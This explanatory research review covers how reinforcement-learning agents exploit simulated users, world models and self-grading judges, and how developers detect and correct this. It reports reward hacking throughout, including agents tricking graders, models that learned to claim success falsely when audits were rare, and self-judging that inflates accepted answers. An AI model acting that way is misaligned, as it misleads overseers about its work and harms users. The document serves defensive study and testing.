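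The average across five games was 57.3% with one simulated reply and 83.8% with none, although one game showed a large difference in the opposite direction. Because the student was copying a teacher rather than maximising a simulated reward, these results are evidence that simulation errors accumulate, but not that agents exploit them.

Short rollouts can miss a reward that comes only at the end of a task. A simulated conversation that stops after two turns, for example, may never reach the refund decision. In robot control, *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that longer simulated rollouts worked better within the range tested, possibly because more of them reached a success that could be rewarded. In *Imagine to Act* (2026), adding simulated phone tasks to real training data raised success by 4.9 points on easy tasks and 8.3 on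 medium ones, but lowered it by 2.7 on hard tasks, which need long, strictly ordered sequences of actions.

One compromise is to start each simulated conversation partway through a real record, shortly before the important decision. Another is to simulate a single reply and have a second model estimate the final reward from there, as in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*. This replaces some of the simulator's errors with errors in the estimate.

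**Penalising disagreement** requires several simulators. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes the usual approach, which subtracts a multiple λ of an uncertainty estimate U from the simulated reward:

adjusted reward = simulated reward − λU

Suppose three simulators put the success rate of immediate refunds at 100%, 90% and 50%, and that of checking first at 76%, 75% and 74%. Refunding has the higher average, at 80% against 75%. If U is the standard deviation and λ = 1, subtracting λU lowers refunding to 58% and checking to 74%. A stricter method, MOReL, ends the simulated run when uncertainty gets too high.

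Comparing stored values or final outcomes makes sense for language simulators, since two correct replies can differ in wording. The penalty doesn't catch errors that all the simulators share. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) found that existing uncertainty estimates still indicate high confidence in situations the model has never experienced. Language models with similar training may also share assumptions, as when several in *EnvSimBench* rejected the same valid latitudes, so three copies of one model are a particularly weak check.

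**Keeping the agent close to its starting policy** limits how far it can move towards an exploit. The usual method is a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the agent's action probabilities have changed. Suppose an agent starts out equally likely to choose either of two actions, and the simulator wrongly scores the worse one 0.05 higher. After fully optimised training, the agent chooses the worse action 62% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99% of the time with β = 0.01. The penalty reduces the damage, but training still favours the worse action, and the penalty would limit a real improvement of the same size just as much.

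The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly concludes that weaker optimisation does not repair an unreliable reward. What the penalty measures also matters, because changing a single tool call can turn a refusal into a refund. One alternative, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) attributes to Laidlaw and colleagues, penalises changes in how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. However, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on fixed data can increase reward hacking when the model later learns online.

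### Recalibrating on real runs

The settings above limit how much an error can influence the agent. Real runs can also correct the error. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that write machine-learning programs for competitions. The real reward is the program's percentile on the competition leaderboard, and measuring it requires running the program. In its method, World Model RL (WMRL), a frozen copy of the agent's starting model reads the program and predicts only the final outcome, not each reply along the way.

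They split the predicted reward into the true reward, a systematic bias and random noise. For training on predicted rewards alone, their bound on the distance from the best possible score contains a term proportional to B², where B is the largest bias. Neither longer training nor smaller updates reduce that term. WMRL adds three steps:

1. It also runs the programs for real in about 10% of the groups of attempts.
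2. At every training step, it uses all the pairs of predicted and real scores so far to fit a curve that never decreases, and replaces each predicted score with the curve's value.
3. It gives the real groups more weight when the corrected predictions become less accurate.

The scores below are average leaderboard percentiles on competitions that the nine-billion-parameter agent had not trained on.

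| Training | MLE-Dojo | DSBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 23.9 | – |
| Predicted rewards only | 16.1 | 28.0 | 330 |
| Predicted and real rewards, uncorrected | 16.8 | 29.5 | not reported |
| Real rewards only | 18.8 | 31.2 | 1,174 |
| WMRL | 21.6 | 32.8 | 349 |

Predicted rewards alone gave more than half the improvement that real rewards did, so an imperfect simulator was still useful. Adding some real runs without the corrections helped only a little. WMRL did better than training on real rewards and used less than a third of the compute. The pattern was the same for the smaller agent.

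The fitted curve never decreases, which limits how well it can counter exploitation. If the simulator scores a bad program above a good one, the curve can at best give them the same score. Only the real groups can correct such a mistake. When the error is the same as at the end of the warm-up phase, each real group counts twice as much as a simulated one, but the real groups together have only about 18% of the total weight. Their share reaches half only when the squared error is eight times as large. A developer who suspects wrong rankings might therefore want more real runs, or a correction that uses more than the predicted score.

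*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents LM2LM, a method that trains an agent to propose changes to how a language model is built or trained. A frozen GPT-6 Sol acts as the simulator and predicts how much each proposal will help, using a list of real results in its prompt that starts with 100 entries. To directly target exploitation of the simulator's errors, Lin and colleagues paused three times during training to run the agent's new proposals that the simulator rated highest, and added the results to the list, for 200 real runs in total.

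When the list stayed fixed in a run extended to 128 steps, the simulator picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time early in training but only 37% of the time by the end, which is worse than guessing. The similarity between predicted and real advantages fell from 0.69 to −0.42, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. The training signal had therefore begun to favour the worse proposals. With recalibration, including a fourth round in the extended run, the simulator still picked the better proposal 61% of the time.

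For example, the simulator predicted that a certain change to a model called NanoChat would help, but it actually did harm. With the fixed list, the share of NanoChat proposals about training methods rose from 30% to 79% by step 64. In the recalibrated run, the first round of real results exposed the mistake, and the share fell to 8%.

Recalibration worked better when Lin and colleagues ran the highest-rated proposals than when they ran randomly chosen ones. With the highest-rated proposals, the recalibrated agent's proposals improved the target models by an average of 17.06 thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of prediction error. With random ones, the average improvement was 10.84, less than the 14.76 they got with no recalibration and 200 results from the start. The simulator's errors cause it to overrate some proposals, so checking the top of the list finds those errors before training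 reinforces them. Random checks can miss these errors and, Lin and colleagues suggest, can also add misleading examples.

Collecting more data from the starting policy is a poor substitute for retraining the simulator on runs from the current policy. In *WoVR* (2026), a robot-control study, increasing the starting-policy data from 1,500 to 2,500 runs raised average success only from 75.8% to 77.5%. Success in the simulator kept rising while real success lagged, until the developers retrained the simulator on the current policy's runs.

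For the refund desk, a developer could regularly replay the tool calls from the highest-reward simulated conversations on a coded copy of the booking system. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* suggests an additional check. Its method replays a real run up to a randomly chosen step, takes a different action there and continues to the end. At the refund desk, this would show what happens in the same conversation when the agent checks eligibility and when it refunds immediately. The developer could then see whether the simulator ranks the two actions correctly, although the customer would still be simulated.

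## Detecting an agent that exploits its simulator

Replaying every simulated conversation on the real system would defeat the purpose of simulating, so developers need signs of exploitation that require less real-world testing. The main sign is that, during training, the reward from the training simulator keeps rising while results with a different simulator or in reality stop improving or get worse. One would expect this pattern when the simulator ranks a worse policy above a better one and training moves the agent from the better to the worse.

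A gap at one moment is much weaker evidence, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) therefore compare scores only between assistants that face the same simulated user. They trained copies of a three-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users. One was a language model instructed to play a person, and another was the same model after fine-tuning on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Two judge models supplied the reward, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100.

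| User in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| A second fine-tuned user, new to all | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The untrained assistant already scores 7.4 points lower with the new user, so the gains from training are more informative than the scores. Training with the role-playing user added 20.0 points with that user but only 11.9 with the new one. Training with the fine-tuned user added 20.2 and 21.7 points, respectively. A larger gain with the new user was therefore possible, although the new user resembles the fine-tuned user more than the role-playing one.

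Even the 11.9 points seem to overstate the improvement, because people who tried both assistants chose the trained one over the untrained one only 50.6% of the time. The same judges produced the training reward and these test scores. An agent that has learned what the judge rewards will still score well if a developer replaces the simulator but keeps the judge.

### A simulated customer at two temperatures

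The clearest experiment on this divergence is in *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026). LOGIGEN generates customer-service tasks similar to those in τ-bench. The tools run on a real database that rejects changes the policy forbids, and a program computes the reward by comparing the final database with the correct one. Only the customer is simulated, so the agent can exploit the simulator only through the customer's messages.

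They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer at a temperature of 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other. They then tested both agents on τ²-Bench at successive stages of training, using either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer.

| Measure | Trained at temperature 0.1 | Trained at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Higher, and levels off sooner | Lower |
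| τ²-Bench with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Stays high | Shows no decline |
| τ²-Bench with GPT-4.1 | Rises and then falls; retail tasks peak around steps 600–700 and then drop sharply | Holds steady or improves, and eventually overtakes the other agent |

Zeng and colleagues publish these results as curves without stating the scores, so the experiment shows the direction of the change and roughly when it happened, but not its precise size.

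A low sampling temperature turns a mild tendency into a near certainty. Sampling at temperature T raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. Suppose the agent asks whether there is anything else it should know. At temperature 1.0, the simulated customer has a 60% chance of revealing everything in her instructions and a 40% chance of answering "no". If the choice depends on a single word, lowering the temperature to 0.1 changes the odds from 1.5:1 to 1.5¹⁰:1, or about 58:1, so she reveals everything 98% of the time.

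That one question now works in almost every conversation, so the agent has little reason to learn which specific questions a case requires. GPT-4.1 might answer "no" to the same wording, leaving the agent without facts it needs. Real tools and exact grading don't prevent this, because the facts are true and the final database is correct.

Zeng and colleagues interpret the decline as this kind of exploitation. The agent might instead have overfitted to a narrow range of conversations without learning to exploit the simulator. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, but more varied customers would help in either case.

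Developers often check for overfitting by holding back some tasks, but the tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 show that this can miss an agent that exploits its simulator. The low-temperature agent kept its high scores on a separate benchmark as long as the customer was played by the same model as in training. LOGIGEN's main result comes from the same kind of test, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer in both training and testing. Its best agent scores 79.5% on τ²-Bench, compared with 40.7% for the model before training. Training at a temperature of 1.0 makes exploitation less likely, but a score with GPT-4.1 as the customer would be more convincing.

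### Loopholes in the rules or errors in the simulator

An agent can also earn surprising rewards by finding a real loophole in rules that the simulator applies correctly. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, had to distinguish this from exploiting the simulator. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated institutions, 32 of which use real regulations as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes.

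A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model writes a plan for doing well under the rules, such as flying as cheaply as possible under an airline's ticket conditions. Gemini 3 Flash then matches the plan to actions on a fixed list, predicts their effects from a written description, and calculates a score. The Qwen model is given the rules and scoring criteria, but not the list of actions or the description of their effects. After training on these scores, the Qwen model rediscovered loopholes behind 61% of the historical amendments to the rules, and 91% of the strategies it found matched an amendment.

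If Gemini had misread the plans, the high scores would reflect its errors and not the regulations. Liu and colleagues tested for this in two ways.

First, eight annotators checked how Gemini had translated 64 plans into actions, with two annotators per plan. They accepted the translation in 115 of 128 judgements (89.8%), and both annotators rejected it for only one plan. All the objections concerned the 46 plans in which Gemini had recorded at least one action. Both annotators accepted the translation for 34 of those (74%).

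This is good evidence that Gemini usually understood the plans, but weaker evidence against exploitation. The sample covered every regulation and stage of training, whereas exploitation would be concentrated in the highest-scoring plans. The annotators also did not see the predicted effects or the score, so they could not have caught an error in either.

In the second check, Liu and colleagues tested whether the policy model could predict the simulator's preferences. They showed it 441 pairs of plans, each pair written for the same prompt at the same stage of training, with one plan that had scored points and one that had not. The model saw each pair in both orders and picked the higher-scoring plan 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Its accuracy was 66.0% when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so order influenced its choices far more than content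 did. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the discovered strategies are not simply an artefact of the simulator's preferences.

The probe is evidence against one kind of exploitation, in which the model has a view of what Gemini prefers and can apply it when asked. But reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely whether or not the model can explain why it was rewarded. The small network that Ha and Schmidhuber trained in simulated Doom learned to put out fireballs even though it could not answer questions at all. Similarly, in SocioHack, when the policy model judged the loopholes found in training, it flagged only 37% as exploitative.

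The result also does little to support the rival explanation. The prompt contained the rules and the scoring criteria, so a model that had learned to recognise good loopholes should have been able to pick the better plan too. Near-random answers are therefore about as likely under either explanation. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether they tested the trained or the original weights, and a test of the original weights could not show what the model learned in training.

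The matches with real amendments are more persuasive, since a quirk of Gemini's would not obviously coincide with a loophole that regulators later closed. But the untrained model matched 54% of the amendments with the same number of attempts, so many of the matches reflect what the model knew before training. Gemini also decided what counted as a match, although human labels agreed with it on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. A more direct test would rescore the same plans with a different simulator. Liu and colleagues repeated the training with four other policy models, which varies the agent but not the simulator, the possible source of the error.

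### Simulated users who agree too readily

Developers train language models to be helpful, so the models tend to play cooperative users. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a simulated user may therefore accept wrong work or reveal the correct answer, which its prompt contains so that it can respond sensibly.

They tried to correct this by fine-tuning the simulated user on recorded conversations before training the agent. The agent was a four-billion-parameter Gemma model that either edited documents with a user or tutored a student in mathematics. The editing score, BLEU, measures how much wording the finished document shares with a reference version.

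| What the agent trained with | Editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed recorded conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Prompted simulated user | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulated user | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the prompted user made the agent worse at editing than it had been before training. The reward came from comparing the document with the reference, so that user's approval could not raise it directly. More likely, the user revealed parts of the reference, which let the agent match it without learning to ask what the user wanted. The same kind of user helped in mathematics, however, so an over-agreeable simulator doesn't always harm training.

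The benefit of fine-tuning is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues describe it as alignment with human behaviour, but a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the recorded user messages and also played the user in the tests. Fine-tuning therefore made the training user more like the test user, which would help whether or not either resembles a person.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, offer a less circular test. They trained a simulated user on human conversations and on people's accounts of why they sent each message. They also rewarded it for 13 difficult behaviours found in those accounts, such as gradually changing the goal or declining to clarify a request. They then froze it, trained one agent with it and another with GPT-5.5 as the user, and tested both agents with nine simulated users that neither had trained with. The first agent did better with all nine, averaging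 29.5 points to the second's 26.1. This supports training with more realistic users, but it doesn't show that the second agent exploited GPT-5.5. The second agent may have learned less because GPT-5.5 was easier to work with.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), small assistants rewarded directly by a trained simulated user scored higher on WildBench, a benchmark of requests from real users, than assistants rewarded by an external judge. Because WildBench is separate from the simulator, this is reasonable evidence that rewards from a simulated user don't inevitably lead an assistant to exploit the simulator.

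### What a missing or inconsistent user teaches

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a blog post about why language models keep cheating on tasks, argues that a simulated user can also distort training by not rewarding the agent for admitting failure.

1. Some training environments have no simulated user. An agent that has run out of legitimate ideas gains nothing by reporting that it is stuck, so only persistence can earn a reward.
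2. A developer may add tasks where giving up is correct, such as editing a file that doesn't exist. If the agent can always discover the problem quickly, it learns that giving up pays early in a task but never after long effort.
3. Different suppliers build environments whose users reward different responses to the same difficulty. With no consistent rule to learn, the agent falls back on pressing ahead with the task.

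As the agent becomes more capable, it presses ahead partly by finding ways to cheat the grader. The post presents this as speculation and says it has no direct evidence that simulated users are careless or inconsistent.

The first step follows fairly directly from how GRPO works. Suppose three of four attempts at an impossible task honestly report that it is impossible and earn 0, while the fourth tricks the grader and earns 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each honest report gets an advantage of −0.58 and the trick gets +1.73. The third step is less certain because a model might recognise each supplier's environments and learn a separate rule for each, a possibility also raised in the post.

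The test set needs tasks that cannot be completed, including some where this becomes clear only after many steps. At the refund desk, for example, the booking system might time out every time the agent tries to process a valid refund. The agent should tell the customer and pass the case to a colleague. But if the simulated customer never accepts this and the judge gives 0 to every unfinished refund, the agent may learn to issue a travel certificate that the policy doesn't allow. Testing with a different simulator model won't reveal the problem if its simulated customers also never accept a handoff.

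### A test plan

The tests below require saved copies of the agent from several stages of training, including the start. Every copy should attempt the same tasks.

| Test | Result that points to exploitation | Result that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the simulator model | Later copies improve with the training simulator but stall or get worse with others | Every copy loses about the same amount with the new simulator |
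| Vary temperature and persona | Later copies lose much more than earlier ones | All copies lose about equally |
| Replay suspicious rollouts in an executable environment | Simulated successes fail at the same kind of step, increasingly often as training goes on | Failures are scattered and no more common than at the start |
| Read the highest-reward rollouts | The reward depends on wording or steps that achieve nothing in the task | The reward depends on steps the task really needs |

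The replacement simulator should come from a different developer, and the test is worth repeating with a different judge as well. Results from small samples can easily be misleading. If success is around 50%, a test with 200 conversations per copy can reliably detect only a drop of about 10 points, and detecting a 5-point drop takes nearly 800 per copy. Running the same tasks with each copy somewhat reduces the number of conversations needed.

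Agreement between several simulators is reassuring only if they don't share the same faults. In a test by Phan and colleagues, one agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users but with 82% to 84% of the users played by three leading commercial models. Comparing those three models with one another would not have shown that their success rates were all too high.

**Temperature and persona** are easier to change, because the developer can keep the same simulator model. However, if the model gives a helpful reply 95% of the time even at a temperature of 1.0, a trick that depends on that reply will usually still work, so a stable score is weak evidence of safety. Higher temperatures can also make a simulated customer contradict her instructions, which lowers the scores of even those agents that don't exploit the simulator.

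Personas might include an impatient customer, one who withholds information, and one who accepts a refusal. Phan and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues (2026), who found that handwritten instructions like these lead models to exaggerate the behaviour. A drop in performance with a single extreme persona may therefore mean only that the persona is unrealistic.

A replay on a coded copy of the booking system should start from the same records as the simulated conversation. Zeng and colleagues provide a measure of how far the final database is from the correct one. For two databases a and b, it counts the rows that appear in only one of them, across all tables T:

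DIFF(a, b) = Σ_T | rows(T, a) △ rows(T, b) |

The measure ignores details such as timestamps and automatically assigned numbers. If the agent wrongly cancels one reservation and nothing else changes, the difference is 2, because the original row is missing and an altered row has been added.

Suspicious rollouts include those with unusually high rewards and those on tasks where the agent fails after a simulator swap. The developer should also replay a random sample, since any imperfect simulator produces some false successes. If 10% of simulated successes fail on replay at the start of training and 40% fail at the end, training has probably moved the agent towards the simulator's errors. Replay checks only the tools, so it would have revealed nothing wrong in the LOGIGEN experiment, where every tool was real.

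Reviewers should start reading where the reward jumps. In one SocioHack setting about social-media engagement, the trained model's best score was roughly 25 times the best score from repeated prompting. A jump that large could come from a real loophole or from an error in the simulator's arithmetic, and a person can often tell which by checking the calculation.

The airline plan that Liu and colleagues publish recommends buying a ticket with a stop at the traveller's real destination, skipping the last flight, and carrying only hand luggage, because a checked bag would continue to the final airport. These steps make sense, but the plan also includes the claim that the traveller "achieves a high-reward score", which does nothing to lower the fare. A developer can delete that claim and score the plan again several times. If the average score falls, the simulator is rewarding the claim. If it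 falls only when the developer removes the luggage instruction, the plan depends on a real feature of the rules.

Some exploits look like good work. For example, an agent that has learned to ask twice for an insurance record will appear careful to anyone reading the conversation. Comparing late rollouts with early ones would reveal the new habit, and replaying the second lookup on the coded copy would show that the record doesn't exist.

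## Grading an agent with its own model

A person can read a few dozen suspicious rollouts, but training needs a score for every rollout, so a language model often does the grading. The cheapest option is the agent's own model, which is already running and has about the same knowledge of the task as the agent. However, it may give its own work higher scores than it deserves. Researchers disagree about how much models do this, partly because the same pattern of scores can appear when a model's answers are better or when it makes ordinary errors of judgement.

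### What counts as self-preference

Suppose a judge scores answers out of 10 and gives its own answers 8.1 on average and other models' answers 7.0. The gap of 1.1 doesn't measure bias, because the judge's answers may be better. To find out, a developer needs gold scores from an independent source, such as human experts. If the judge's own answers average 7.4 on the gold scores, the judge has inflated their scores by 0.7.

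Whether that 0.7 is self-preference depends on how the judge treats everyone else.

| | Judge's score | Gold score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answers | 8.1 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| Others' answers, if the judge scores them accurately | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Others' answers, if the judge is generous to everyone | 7.0 | 6.3 | 0.7 |

If the judge scores others accurately, the gap of 1.1 consists of 0.4 points of better quality and 0.7 points of self-preference. If it is generous to everyone, its own answers really are 1.1 points better, and there is no self-preference at all. So the quantity to measure is

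self-preference = (inflation of its own answers) − (inflation of others' answers)

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) shows how the simple gap can mislead. In the study, models audited solutions to science problems for unsound shortcuts. GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of other models', which looks like leniency towards itself. But two other auditors flagged only 21.6% of GPT-5.2's solutions, so GPT-5.2 was 13.7 points stricter on its own work than they were. If they had flagged 28.2% of the other models' solutions, GPT-5.2 would have been stricter than they were by the same margin on those solutions too. The study still barred models from auditing themselves, a sensible precaution when the bias is this hard to measure.

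Self-preference also has at least two possible causes, which call for different remedies. First, a judge may favour text that is predictable to it, and its own writing usually is the most predictable. A developer can test for this by comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for equally predictable answers from other models. Second, the judge may recognise its own answers and favour them for that reason. Because a judge might recognise its writing without favouring it, the developer should ask it whether it wrote each answer and check whether its scores are more inflated when it says yes. Disguising the author should help if the cause is recognition. If the cause is predictability, replacing the judge with a closely related model might change little, because the agent's writing would probably be predictable to that model too.

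### The DBG score

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures self-preference by comparing pairs of answers. The judge sees its own answer next to another model's, in both orders, and picks the better one. Three other models decide the gold verdict by majority vote. The DBG score (for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is the win rate the judge gives its own answers minus their win rate in the gold verdicts. A judge's general leniency cancels out because it raises both answers in a pair.

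In symbols, let δ be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival, b the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ the logistic function, which turns a difference in quality into a probability of winning:

DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

The same bias produces a higher DBG score when the two answers are closer in quality. With b = 0.4 and two equally good answers, the judge's answer wins 60% of the time instead of 50%, a DBG score of 10 points. If the judge's answer is much better (δ = 3), the same bias raises its win rate only from 95.3% to 96.8%. A developer should therefore compare the judge with models of about its own ability.

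Gold verdicts can reverse the conclusion about whether a model favours itself as a judge. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself 52.3% of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama as the judge gave Qwen only 50.0%, which suggests a small bias in Qwen's favour. The gold verdicts gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen underrated itself relative to them, with a DBG score of −2.2 points. The gold verdicts are also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons, although the overall win rates were close, at 66% and 63%.

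Small models had much higher DBG scores. Against the same Llama model, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters scored 41.7 points and one with 14 billion scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger judges are less biased. But a small model could also score high because it can't tell good answers from bad ones. If its answers should win 8% of the time and it chooses at random, it picks its own answers 50% of the time and gets a DBG score of 42 points without favoring its own work.

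### How much survives a fair comparison

Early evidence pointed to familiarity as a cause of self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first released in 2024) compared eight models' judgments with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models.

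They then measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. Four of the six models they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. Most of the six showed about the same preference whether or not they had written the answer themselves. They concluded that familiarity was probably the real source of the bias, but they could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, because they could not obtain its perplexities.

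*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested self-preference on mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and code, where answers can be verified. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. In mathematics, when exactly one answer was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was right 96.6% of the time, so in that sense almost all of its self-preference was legitimate. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

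These two figures are compatible because a strong model is usually right in such disputes. Suppose it is right in 96 of 100. If it chooses its own answer whenever it is right and 86% of the time when it is wrong, about 97% of its votes for itself are correct. Its overall accuracy would look high even though it would catch only 14% of its own mistakes.

The 86% is hard to interpret because a control is missing. A model that got a question wrong probably finds it difficult, and might have accepted any model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by reproducing four earlier studies. Wherever a judge had voted on its own inferior answer, they replaced that answer with an inferior one from another model, keeping the question and the rival answer the same. Self-preference is only the amount by which the judge votes for its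 own inferior answer more often than for the replacement.

On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. For each kind of task, the table averages the published results over the judges tested.

| Task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
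|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 35% | 11.0 points |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 49% | 6.9 |
| Following instructions | 38% | 6.6 |
| Translation | 32% | 4.8 |
| Code | 33% | 4.4 |
| Mathematics | 39% | 2.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 33% | −2.5 |
| News summaries | 48% | −20.7 |

The half-billion-parameter Qwen model fits the guessing explanation almost perfectly. It chose its own worse answer with a probability of 49.8%, and the excess was −0.2 points. Self-preference remains mainly in larger models. On the knowledge questions, the excess for Qwen2.5 rises steadily from 2.8 points at three billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. This largely reconciles the earlier studies, since small judges make many errors unrelated to authorship, while large ones make fewer but do favour their own answers.

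The control might remove slightly too much. If the substitute answer comes from a model closely related to the judge, the control removes any preference for the whole model family along with the effect of the judge's uncertainty. Some samples are also tiny. The 72-billion-parameter model had an excess of 20 points in mathematics, but Roytburg and colleagues had only 20 of its mistakes to test.

Newer models still seem to have the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 judges to mark answers against lists of yes-or-no criteria. They divided the rate at which each judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. When judging whether programs would pass tests, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. It was right about 97% of all the tests, so the high ratio comes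 from a small number of errors. When programs were grouped by how hard they were to judge, the ratio was about 14 for the harder ones and zero for the easiest. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, only two of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1.

They also revisited the two possible causes, familiarity and recognition, using the nine judges with open weights. Among the most predictable texts, where familiarity should make little difference, the ratio was still 1.48 for code but only 1.03 for medical advice. Familiarity might therefore explain most of the effect in conversation, but not in code. Recognition was more strongly associated with leniency. For code, the ratio was 1.88 when the judge identified the answer as its own and 0.72 when it did not. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the leniency, because the answers a judge recognises may differ in other ways too.

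A developer can test a proposed judge in the same way, by having it grade wrong answers that the agent and an unrelated model gave to the same questions. As with the simulator swaps, detecting a difference of a few points requires a large sample.

### When the score becomes the reward

In training, it matters much less why the judge accepts a wrong answer, because the agent can exploit the error whatever its cause. The judges in the table chose their own wrong mathematics answers with an average probability of 39%, and only two percentage points of that depended on who wrote the answer.

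A constant bias, on the other hand, does no harm. Write the judge's score for rollout i as its true quality plus an inflation, Rᵢ = Qᵢ + bᵢ. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which leaves

Rᵢ − R̄ = (Qᵢ − Q̄) + (bᵢ − b̄)

If the judge adds 0.7 to the score of everything the agent writes, the second bracket is zero and the agent learns exactly as it would from accurate scores. Inflation does harm when it varies between the agent's rollouts, because training then makes the most inflated ones more likely.

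Suppose the agent correctly refuses the refund in half of its conversations at the refund desk. These conversations have a true quality of 8.0, and the judge scores them 8.2. In the other half, the agent wrongly grants the refund but ends with a confident account of the policy. These have a true quality of 6.8, but the judge scores them 8.0. The judge's average score is 8.1 and the average gold score is 7.4, as in the earlier example. The judge still ranks the two behaviours correctly, but by a margin of only 0.2, which can't be seen from the average inflation of 0.7. If the agent then finds a phrase that adds 0.3 to the score of a wrongful refund, the ranking reverses.

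*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) produced this effect in a real model. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, the judge accepted 93.8% of the answers, up from 71.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

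As a control, Zhou rewarded answers for matching the known solution instead. The judge's acceptance rate then no longer diverged from the true accuracy, which rose by about three points, so the judge's reward had caused the problem, not the training algorithm. In a second control, Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade the later answers. It accepted 89% of the wrong ones, compared with 65% before training. The wrong answers had become more convincing, so using a frozen copy of the agent as the judge would not have prevented the problem.

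How bad this can get depends on the agent's accuracy a. If the judge accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a

Zhou kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning, which allowed a gap of up to 80 points, and the observed gap was 73.5. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only 8.6 points. The large gap therefore comes from a deliberately handicapped agent. But developers are most tempted to use self-grading on new, hard tasks, where accuracy is low and nobody has written down the answers. The effect also varied between runs, appearing in three out of five when a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was both agent and judge.

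An agent can exploit errors in its own judge even without training. When Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each problem and pick the one it rated highest, the gap between its rating and the real pass rate grew from 20 to 59 points. The real pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

Some self-rewarding methods replace the judge with a vote. Fan and colleagues, for example, ran experiments that rewarded agreement with the model's most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. If the agent would grant an invalid refund 55% of the time, refunds win most of the votes and earn most of the reward, and the agent eventually grants every one. The vote can also strengthen a correct habit, so it helps most where the agent is already usually right.

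IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a more direct case of self-grading. In one experiment, presented at a 2026 conference, models answered questions and reported whether their answers were correct. When audits were infrequent, the models learned to claim success whether or not they were right. IBM also found that exploits learned in one test environment could carry over to new tasks and to other models trained on the first model's outputs.

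Occasional audits may not be enough to keep an agent honest. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for claiming success, 0 for admitting failure, and −P if an audit exposes a false claim. If the developer audits a share α of claims, a false claim earns (1 − α) − αP on average. This is less than the reward for admitting failure only if α is greater than 1/(1 + P). With a penalty of 1, the developer would have to audit more than half of all claims, and with a penalty of 9, more than a tenth.

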